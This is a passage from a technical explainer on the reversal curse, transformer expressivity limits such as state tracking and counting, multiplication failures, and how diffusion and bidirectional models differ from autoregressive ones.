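GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a parent of a popular celebrity 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it could name the child for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what text GPT-4 learned from. The reverse question may also be harder, since many people can share the name of a celebrity's mother. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer because OpenAI had trained it to protect private individuals. That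 can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 base models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The figures for GPT-4 are from 2023, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence is about recall in general. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. These results suggest that current models still can't always retrieve the facts they store, but they cover recall failures of every kind, so they don't measure how common the reversal curse still is.

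### Training strengthens only one direction

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the penalty at the title is

−log p(title | Daphne Barrington is the director of)

The optimiser lowers this penalty by changing the weights so that the name makes the title more likely. The name comes first, so its own penalty doesn't depend on the title, and training never rewards the network for producing the name after the title.

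Berglund and colleagues suggest that this training may add information about the film to the network's representation of Barrington. Adding information about Barrington to the representation of the film would also make sense, but it wouldn't lower the penalty on this sentence.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed this in very small models. Their simplest case amounts to a table with one weight for each ordered pair of tokens, which determines how strongly one token predicts the other. The weight from Tom to John and the weight from John to Tom are separate entries. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, every weight starts at zero, and training on "Tom is the parent of John" raises one weight to 10:

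| Weight | Before training | After training | Probability of the right answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Tom to John | 0 | 10 | 96% |
| From John to Tom | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The 0.1% is what the model would get by picking a token at random. Real training would also slightly lower Tom's weights to other tokens, but it wouldn't change the second row.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the direction the model has seen, but in the other direction it never rises above 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary. This holds even if the training data contain many other pairs in both directions, so examples showing that "parent of" and "child of" are opposites aren't enough. The proof assumes three-token sentences, with one token per name, and weights that start at zero.

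Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer to test whether larger networks behave differently. The training data contained 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing directions, and the weights for those directions stayed close to zero.

Always strengthening both directions wouldn't be a good solution, because many sentences don't work in reverse. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a model trained on "John is tall" shouldn't learn to write "tall is John". A model has to learn which relations have an inverse and what each inverse is.

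### Is the cause the architecture, the objective or the data?

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the failure by the order in which a model learns to predict tokens. The probability that A and B occur together can be split in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

Next-token training on text where A comes first teaches the model p(A) and p(B | A). In principle, the reverse follows from these:

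p(A | B) = p(B | A) · p(A) / p(B)

To use this formula, though, a system would have to compute p(B | A) for every possible A and compare the results. For the invented director, it would have to compute how likely the film title is to follow each name it has learned. When a language model answers a question, it instead computes p(A | B) directly, and training has never corrected that estimate. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse, because the model is accurate for one way of factorizing the probability and inaccurate for another.

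They tested the idea with made-up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. A model trained on next-token prediction found the value for a given key 100% of the time and the key for a given value 0% of the time. A model trained to restore randomly hidden tokens got 100% in both directions when they varied the share of tokens hidden, but only 21–22% in both directions when they fixed it. They report consistent results when they used the same network design for every objective. This matched comparison shows that the training objective can produce or remove the failure in a small task.

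Evidence from larger models is similar. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, and Llama answered none. The two models differ in many other ways, but changing Llama's fine-tuning objective raised its score by about 70 percentage points. Masked diffusion models, which also learn to restore hidden tokens, are less prone to the reversal curse as well. However, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the training objective alone doesn't explain why.

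*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-token prediction doesn't favour reading from left to right, because the training loss is the same for a body of text and its mirror image, provided the tokenizer and positional encoding change to match. The proof is less informative than it sounds because it reverses the causal mask along with the text, so the network still predicts each token from the same neighbours as before. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that, by the chain rule of probability, a perfect model would reach the same total loss in either direction.

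Even so, a model trained with a loss that favours neither direction learns only the order that appears in its training text. If we trained a model only on mirrored text, it would learn to produce Barrington's name after the film title but fail at the original task.

The failure also depends on the training data. If the training text contains a fact in both orders, ordinary next-token training can teach both directions. Most famous facts probably appear both ways, which hides the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that many facts are mentioned rarely or only once, so the gaps remain even after training on trillions of tokens. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of footballers in which each entry starts with the player's name. A model might memorise every entry and still invent names when someone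 asks for players of a certain nationality.

So the reversal curse occurs only when the training text states a fact in one order and the objective teaches only that order. The transformer alone doesn't cause it, since the same network can learn both directions with a different objective or different data. Competing companies mostly train their models with next-token prediction on overlapping public text, so we should expect those models to have many of the same gaps.

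### Training on reversed text

The most direct fix is to add the missing order to the training data. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed. Reversing "Cruise was born … to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" word by word puts Cruise after his mother but also turns her name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another version finds names first and keeps their words in order, so the reversed text begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "Cruise".

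In a test with invented names, this detail made a large difference:

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Also reversed with names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing random chunks of text also worked, as long as the chunks could be at least as long as a name. Kitouni and colleagues' account explains this pattern. To answer a reversed question, the model has to read the description and then produce the name in its normal order, and word-by-word reversal never trains it to do that.

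The benefit was smaller for less artificial facts. In a test with biographies of invented people, keeping names intact raised accuracy from 0% to 99% when the question gave all six details about a person, but accuracy stayed at 0% when the question gave only the date of birth. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the details in the reversed text, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together rather than from each one alone.

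They also trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a second copy in which most of the text was reversed word by word, then tested them on real celebrities. Given a celebrity's parent, the model named the right child on its best guess 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary model that had the same amount of training. With ten guesses, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%. These models were too small to have learned much about celebrities in either direction, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work at a larger scale. The method also doubles the amount of text to process.

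### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved reversal without explicitly adding reversed facts. They added statements that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and they offer a theoretical explanation for why this helps.

A small version of the weight table shows the idea. Suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and the extra statements have also taught it to link each name to itself:

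| | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | ? | 1 |

Ma and colleagues show that gradient descent on their one-layer model tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows of a table resemble each other. If the missing entry is 0, the nuclear norm of this table is about 2.24. If it is 1, both rows are the same and the norm falls to 2, so the table with the lower norm includes the reversed fact. Without the identity statements, the two diagonal entries would be 0, and the norm would be lowest with the missing entry at 0 too. This example leaves out the words "husband" and "wife". The full proof includes them but assumes the model represents the two relations as exact opposites.

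Zhu and colleagues' proof that one-layer models can't reverse facts doesn't contradict this, because it treats two of the transformer's weight matrices as a single matrix. Ma and colleagues keep the two matrices separate, and training them as a product creates the preference for a small nuclear norm.

In a real language model, the plain version failed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model of one billion parameters on 100 couples with randomly paired names. With statements like "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned the reversed facts. They then changed the training questions to these:

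- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The model correctly answered about half of the questions like "The wife of Bob is?" when the question about Alice's husband's name was repeated six times. When trained on the forward facts alone, it answered none correctly. A parent-and-child version of the test gave similar results.

Ma and colleagues describe this as training without the reversed facts, and none of the questions directly states that Bob's wife is Alice. But Alice is the answer to the question about the wife of Alice's husband. If the network represents "Alice's husband" much as it represents "Bob", it has nearly practised the reversed question. This would agree with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which compared several training objectives and found that models learn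 to reverse a fact only if training makes them predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of as one fact they could use both ways.

The method is also fragile. Accuracy fell to 12% when Ma and colleagues halved the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It also fell as names took up more tokens, from nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers to about 50% for typical two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The way the tokenizer splits names seems to affect how well the method works, though the tokenizer doesn't cause the reversal curse.

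### Models share the gap more than the answer

When training gives a model no link from B to A, it also doesn't make any particular wrong answer more likely. In Ma and colleagues' theory, a model trained only on forward facts gives every candidate name the same score. Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' probabilities, with the correct name no more likely than a random one. If two models each pick at random from 30 names and both are wrong, they will pick the same name only 3.4% of the time (1/29).

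In a real example from Golovneva and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama-2 could both continue the American national anthem from a given line, but neither could identify the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". GPT-4 gave the line about the rockets' red glare, and Llama-2 gave one about the land of the free.

Models can also decline to answer. In their test with real celebrities, Berglund and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. If several models decline, they share the same gap, but they don't mislead anyone with a false answer.

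There are exceptions, because a model that can't recall a fact may fall back on some other habit. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with the plain identity statements, the model answered "Bob" to "The wife of Bob is?" about 60% of the time, apparently because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Two models with that habit would often give the same wrong answer. Several models could also give the same wrong answer if a familiar surname leads them to guess the same famous person.

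## Which tasks are hard for every transformer?

There is a mathematical argument that no transformer, however it was trained, can solve certain tasks in a single pass once the input is long enough. The reversal curse, by contrast, isn't a limit of the transformer architecture. Models also fail at easier tasks that the argument doesn't cover, so it explains less of their behaviour than it might seem to.

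### Tracking swapped rooms

Suppose Ann is in room 1, Bob in room 2 and Cat in room 3. Ann and Bob swap rooms, then Bob and Cat swap. Ann is now in room 2, Bob in 3 and Cat in 1. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, Ann ends up in room 3, Bob in 1 and Cat in 2, so the result depends on the order of the swaps.

Going through the swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A transformer can't do this in one pass, because it processes all the swaps in parallel and the number of steps it can do in sequence depends on its number of layers, which doesn't grow with the input. A faster method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough input would still need more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

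Some tasks have a shortcut, such as working out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch. You only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even (its parity). The order doesn't matter, so a network can count all the flips at once. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for tracking swaps among five or more people, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

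Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of their inputs are 1. They proved that such circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, with no more layers of gates for long inputs than for short ones.

The exact result concerns inputs of n tokens and has four assumptions:

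- The number of layers doesn't depend on n.
- Every value inside the network has at most O(log n) bits.
- The feed-forward networks need only an amount of memory proportional to the size of their input.
- The model answers immediately, without reading any text it has written itself.

Under these assumptions, logspace-uniform TC⁰ circuits can simulate the transformer. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in n. "Logspace-uniform" means that a single program can construct the circuit for each n using O(log n) memory.

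Tracking swaps belongs to a class of problems called NC¹, where the circuit's depth may grow with log n, as in the pairing method. With five or more objects, it is one of the hardest problems in the class. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other problem in NC¹ can be converted into tracking five objects. A transformer that could do this on inputs of every length would therefore imply that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most experts think they are different, but nobody has proved it.

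The limit doesn't depend much on the details of the network. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to transformers with far more numerical precision than is practical, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that it also applies to state-space models.

However, the theorem doesn't give a length at which any particular model must fail. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that inputs can grow without limit in the theory, while real models have a fixed maximum length. The pairing method needs only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, so a network with 60 layers might have enough depth for them.

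### Why written steps help

A model that writes out intermediate steps can go through the swaps in order. After each swap it writes down who is where, and for the next swap it only needs to read its last note. Each token takes another pass through the network, so sequential computation grows with the length of the text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers can combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects if they write out intermediate steps, but not without those steps if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for any task that involves tracking a finite number of states. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. These proofs show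 that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested this on current models. When Qwen3.8-27B had to combine two rearrangements of five items, it was right in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 with written steps. With written steps, it also got every case right at 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, but at 256 its steps were fully correct in only one of four cases.

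Lee also gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning, GPT-6.2 Sol and a Gemini 4 model solved four each, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. Sonnet wrote about 30 reasoning tokens per swap whether there were 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, which agrees with the theory that the number of steps must grow in proportion to the input.

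The models that failed could read the individual swaps but had trouble combining them. When Lee asked seven models only to list the swaps and used an ordinary program to apply them in order, every model's list led to the right answer on every document. The study was small, with only five documents of each length, and came from a company.

### Do models fail where the theory predicts?

The failure on two rearrangements can't be due to the theoretical limit, because even a shallow network has enough depth for two. The model usually gave the last rearrangement as its answer, as if it were the only one.

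*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests the theory more systematically with StateBench, a benchmark with four kinds of task, each based on a different way of changing variables in a program. The last column refers to an idealised transformer with O(log n) bits of precision, which divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score.

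| Change | Example | Can the idealised transformer track it at any length? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | yes |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | yes |
| Update a value using itself | x = x + 5 | yes |
| Swap two variables | x, y = y, x | no, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |

Parity belongs in the third row, since flipping a switch changes its state based on its current state.

Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did well on the first two kinds of task but fell to chance level on the third and fourth when the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. If the theoretical limit explained these results, the models should have done well on the third kind too.

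Small transformers that the researchers trained on these tasks fell even further short. Their training sequences contained 8 to 256 changes, and on longer sequences they eventually failed even when each value was set only once. They never fully learned swaps, even at the lengths used in training.

Models struggle with tasks much easier than those the theorem rules out. One possible reason is that real networks are weaker than the idealised one. If numerical precision stays fixed as the input grows, an ordinary transformer may be able to track only values that are set once, though this depends on how the theory models rounding. Training may also fail to find a solution that exists.

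### Why averaging makes counting hard

Counting is simpler than tracking swaps, but attention isn't well suited to it. The attention weights add up to 1, so attention computes an average, not a sum. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100". Half the digits in each are ones, so without positional information or a causal mask, attention produces the same average for both. The network can get the proportion of ones from this average, but not the number of ones.

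Position information removes this obstacle, since a network with access to the input's length can turn a proportion into a count. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analysed two ways of doing this.

One hard task is counting how many times each token appears. If each kind of token has its own coordinate in the network's vectors, the average of those vectors contains the proportion of each token separately. This requires vectors with at least as many numbers as there are different tokens. Vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, but the vectors usually have only a few thousand numbers, so different tokens have to overlap and their counts interfere.

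The other is to attend only to copies of the token in question. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the feed-forward network has to convert this weight back into c. The weights for neighbouring counts quickly become hard to tell apart:

| Number of copies | Weight of each copy | Difference from the weight for one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
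| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width of the feed-forward network must grow in proportion to the input's length for this method to stay exact. A network of fixed size that relies on this method will therefore miscount on long enough inputs.

They also prove a limit that applies to any method. For some input with N copies of one token, the error in the count is at least

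N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)ᴸ R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, L the number of layers, m the size of the vocabulary and d the length of the vectors. K₁, K₂ and R limit the size of the weights and of the input vectors. The formula is of little use for large models. With 32 layers, 32 heads and K₁ = K₂ = 1, the first factor of the subtracted term is 32³², or more than 10⁴⁸. The guaranteed error is then negative, and so uninformative, for any realistic N unless the other quantities are tiny.

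When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count, errors rose as the vocabulary grew, until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. Longer vectors and more layers delayed this but didn't prevent it. The paper says accuracy drops sharply once the vocabulary size exceeds the vector length, but it describes a steady decline when it reports the results.

Yehudai and colleagues also asked four existing models of two to four billion parameters to count without written steps. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 became much worse as the sequences grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made much smaller errors that still increased with length. They conclude that the remaining failure is inherent in the architecture and not a result of poor training data. But all four models are transformers, so the differences between them suggest that training matters a lot. The experiment also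 can't rule out that better training would reduce the remaining errors.

### Three explanations for a failure

When a transformer gets a task wrong, it is easy to conclude that transformers can't do it. There are at least three possible explanations, and they need different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network can't represent a solution | A proof | Tracking five swapped objects in one pass on inputs of any length (if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) |
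| Training doesn't find the solution | The same network succeeds after different training | Multiplying four-digit numbers |
| The model has the answer but doesn't output it | Researchers can read the answer inside the network and show that later layers override it | Possibly counting repeated words |

Multiplication is the clearest case of a failure of training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network with four attention heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of the products completely right. They then trained a second network of the same design on examples that included the working, removing a little more of it at each stage until only the question and answer were left. This network got 100% right without writing any steps, so two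 layers are enough for the task.

The difficulty lies in the middle digits. In 12 × 34, the last digit of the answer is the last digit of 2 × 4, which is 8. The tens digit comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so it is 0 and 1 is carried. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, which gives 408. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, digit k of the answer is

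cₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry) mod 10

When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right of the answer depends directly on four products of digit pairs and on six more through the carry. Under ordinary training, the network learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. The successful network computed products of digit pairs in its first layer, stored them at different positions in the text, and used its second layer to collect the relevant ones.

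Bai and colleagues also found a simpler fix, which was to keep the ordinary training but also train the network to predict the running total for each digit. It then reached 99%. They argue that a larger network doesn't help, because one with 12 layers did no better under ordinary training. But they cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly.

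*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires combining distant digits only because the numbers are written on a single line. If the products are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This explains the difficulty differently, but it also implies that multiplication isn't too complex for a neural network.

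### Does the model know the count?

Most of the evidence that models have the right answer but fail to output it comes from counting. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* used prompts such as a list of ten "apple"s. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, although simple probes could predict the correct number almost perfectly from the models' internal vectors. The paper found that a late feed-forward network overrides the count.

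These failures aren't a limit of transformers. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B counted the apples correctly, and the 3B Llama model did too when commas separated the words. The smallest Llama model correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1.

It is less clear that the failing models had the correct count internally. As with letter counts, a probe might succeed by using only the prompt's length, because every extra apple added one token. Changing the late feed-forward network also rarely produced the right answer. In the smaller Llama model, switching it off never did. In the larger one, replacing its output with an average value changed the answer from 14 to 11 for a list of 10, to 11 for a list of 11, and to 13 for a list of 12. These answers were closer to the true counts, which suggests that some information about length was available and that this network was interfering with it.

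*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* gave seven models the same lists of 3 to 15 different items. The items with about four times as many tokens were random strings, and all seven models counted them better than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. The models' typical errors differed:

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical error on common words |
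|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number when the count is odd |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number when the count is odd |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few medium-sized numbers |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Gemma also tends to answer with even numbers, so the two models may often give the same wrong count.

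This preference may have different causes in Qwen and Gemma. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward network fixed 20–25% of the wrong answers for odd counts in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma. In Qwen2.5-32B, it also spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

These habits depend at least partly on training. For lists of 10 to 15 common words, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even counts than on odd ones, and instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. Asking models to write out the items before giving the number almost eliminated the errors in all three models tested (Qwen, Gemma and OLMo).

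Probes could usually recover the correct count when the models answered wrongly, but they too may have relied on the length of the prompt.

### Position in the input

Language models have also tended to use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. The causal mask can explain part of this, because every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token.

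Suppose an input has ten tokens and each position divides its attention equally among all the tokens it can see. After one layer, the vector at the last position contains a tenth of each token. After two layers, it contains 29% of the first token, 8% of the fifth and 1% of the tenth, because the earlier positions it averages have already absorbed the first token. (This leaves out the direct connections that carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer.)

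The mask therefore favours the beginning of the input, but on its own it would make the end the weakest part rather than the middle, so the end's advantage must have another cause. Positional encodings may favour nearby tokens, and so may training, because the most recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

Position can also have less regular effects. In the repeated-word study, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B reportedly detected a single banana among nine apples only when it was seventh, eighth or tenth in the list. This fits neither a bias toward both ends, because they missed it at the beginning, nor a simple bias toward recent words, because they missed it in ninth place.

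## Do diffusion, state-space and bidirectional models fail differently?

Removing the tokenizer helps show which errors depend on it. Diffusion, state-space and bidirectional models allow similar tests of attention and next-token prediction, because each changes some of the usual design and keeps the rest.

Bidirectional masked models, such as BERT, are transformers without a causal mask, so every position can attend to text on both sides. They are trained to predict randomly hidden tokens. Masked diffusion models are trained in much the same way, but they can also generate text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. LLaDA (eight billion parameters) and Dream (seven billion) are two open examples. State-space models such as Mamba still predict the next token, but use a running summary of fixed size instead of attention.

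| Family | What it changes | What it usually keeps | What we should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional masked | training objective, causal mask | tokenizer, attention, public text | better at reversing facts, no better at spelling |
| Masked diffusion | training objective, causal mask, order of writing | tokenizer, attention, public text | the same, plus errors from writing several tokens at once |
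| State-space | attention | tokenizer, next-token prediction, public text | the same trouble with reversal and spelling, worse copying |

The simplest prediction is that models with the same tokenizer will have similar trouble with spelling. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, note that Dream, a diffusion model, started from the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B and kept its tokenizer. Both models therefore receive "strawberry" as the same tokens and have to learn its spelling indirectly. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result. A diffusion model might still count letters somewhat better, because it goes over its answer several times before finishing.

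### Masked training can teach the missing direction

There is much more evidence about reversal. When masked training hides A in "A is B", the model must predict A from B, which next-token training on the same sentence never requires.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token training with two forms of masked training. The first used the ordinary masked objective, without a causal mask. The second kept an autoregressive model but showed it each fact twice, first with parts hidden and then in full, and trained it to write the full version. Many training facts appeared in both orders, so the models could learn how each relation reverses. The test used facts that had appeared in only one order.

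| Test | Masked model | Autoregressive model with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Models trained with plain next-token prediction scored near zero on all three. The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret because the last two rows compare BERT-Large, a masked model with 340 million parameters, with Gemma-3, which has four billion.

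When training hid other parts of each fact but never the first entity, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three tests. When training never hid the second entity, the masked model couldn't produce it even for questions in the original order, although that entity was visible at every training step. Masked models can therefore have the same kind of gap as autoregressive ones. They avoid it in practice because random hiding eventually makes every part of a fact a prediction target.

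The models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", which would have been false, so they hadn't simply learned that the two names belong together. Their internal vectors suggest that they store the two directions separately. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and simple probes detected no regular step from one to the other. These probes can only detect linear links, so a more complicated one is still possible.

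### How training on one word order reaches the other

Random hiding doesn't fully explain the improvement. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to find A when B comes after the gap, but in the question "B is …", B comes before it. Jeon and colleagues asked why what the model learns from the first arrangement carries over to the second.

Their answer starts from a one-layer diffusion model. When the model fills a gap, every visible token adds something to the score of each candidate. The contribution of B to the score of A is a product:

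contribution = α · Y(A, B)

The stored association Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, and the attention weight α measures how much the gap attends to B. Most recent models use relative positional encodings, which affect attention but not the values it collects, so position changes α but not Y. Training with B on the right therefore raises the same Y(A, B) that the model can use when B is on the left.

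Suppose that there are 1,000 candidates, that training has raised Y(A, B) to 20, and that nothing else affects the scores:

| Situation | Attention to B | Stored association | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, B on the right (as in training) | 0.5 | 20 | 96% |
| Diffusion model, B on the left | 0.3 | 20 | 29% |
| Autoregressive model, B on the left | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1% |

The diffusion model can reverse the fact to the extent that it still attends to B, while the autoregressive model has no association from B to A to retrieve.

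This agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence for separate storage. In Jeon and colleagues' account too, the associations from A to B and from B to A are separate weights. The model reuses the B-to-A association in a different word order.

To test the account, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, with filler around them. They then put the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter. Diffusion models succeeded 34–56% of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, and autoregressive models never did. Changing only the positional encoding had a large effect:

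| Positional encoding | Reversed questions, length 10 | Reversed questions, length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector added to each token | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE (rotates queries and keys by position) | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi (adjusts attention scores by distance) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All of these models scored above 97% in the trained order. The first encoding mixes position into the values, so an association learned on one side of the gap doesn't transfer cleanly to the other. With ALiBi, the part of the attention score that depends on the tokens is identical on both sides. RoPE is in between. Jeon and colleagues prove that its scores on the two sides are positively correlated, but only under a statistical assumption that they don't claim real models satisfy.

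The training objective was the same in every row, so it can't be the whole explanation. But position encoding can't fully explain the results for larger models either. BERT adds learned position vectors to its tokens, like the model in the first row, yet it reversed 60% and 86% of the facts in Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests. BERT had more layers, and its training included many reversed facts. Either may have compensated.

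Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on facts in one order and tested them on the other. These are the scores on reversed questions:

| Training facts | LLaDA and Dream | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48–50% | 0.5–16% |
| Child, then parent | 44–54% | 1–7% |
| T-REx (facts about many kinds of entity) | 35–82% | 0–3% |

The autoregressive models had learned the facts, since they answered 87–100% of the T-REx questions in the trained order. Dream and Qwen2.5-7B are the most useful pair to compare because they share a tokenizer and Dream was initialized from Qwen's weights. Dream answered at least 35% of the reversed questions in every row, while Qwen answered at most 2.3%. The two models are not perfectly matched, because converting Qwen to a diffusion model also involved further training.

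In both diffusion models, attention to the known name was correlated between the two orders, and the correct reversed answer became more likely as the models trained on the other order. The one-layer theory predicts this pattern, but other mechanisms could also produce it in a deep network. Diffusion training weakens the reversal curse, but the models still failed about half of the parent-and-child questions.

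### Filling several gaps at once

Diffusion models also make a kind of error that autoregressive models can't. In a note on terminology, *PIG* (2026) distinguishes two ways of filling masks. A sequential model fills one mask, then runs again with that token in place before filling the next. A parallel model runs once and fills several masks from the same set of probabilities, which is faster but means that no choice can depend on another.

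Suppose a model has to name a US state in two words, and the context leaves three possibilities:

- New York, 40%
- North Carolina, 30%
- South Carolina, 30%

The most likely first word is "New", at 40%, and the most likely second word is "Carolina", at 60%. A model that fills both masks at once with the most likely word for each writes "New Carolina", even though its probabilities are exactly right. If it fills in "New" first and then runs again, it writes "New York".

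*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the two sources of error in parallel filling:

total error = error in each mask's probabilities + error from treating the masks as independent

Better training can reduce the first term, but the second would remain even in a perfect model because it depends only on how strongly the missing words depend on one another. *ParallelBench* (2025) makes the same point and describes a common compromise, in which the model works through blocks of text from left to right and fills masks in parallel only within a block.

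This could create a new shared failure. Two diffusion models trained by different companies on different data would both write "New Carolina" if they learned the right probabilities and filled the two masks together. An autoregressive model would be a good check on such an answer.

How often this happens depends on how cautiously the model fixes tokens. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded the order in which DiffusionGemma, Google's diffusion model built on Gemma 4, fixes its tokens. It fixed an average of about 6 tokens per step in short factual answers and about 26 in mathematics. It tended to work from left to right, except in structured data, where the order was close to arbitrary.

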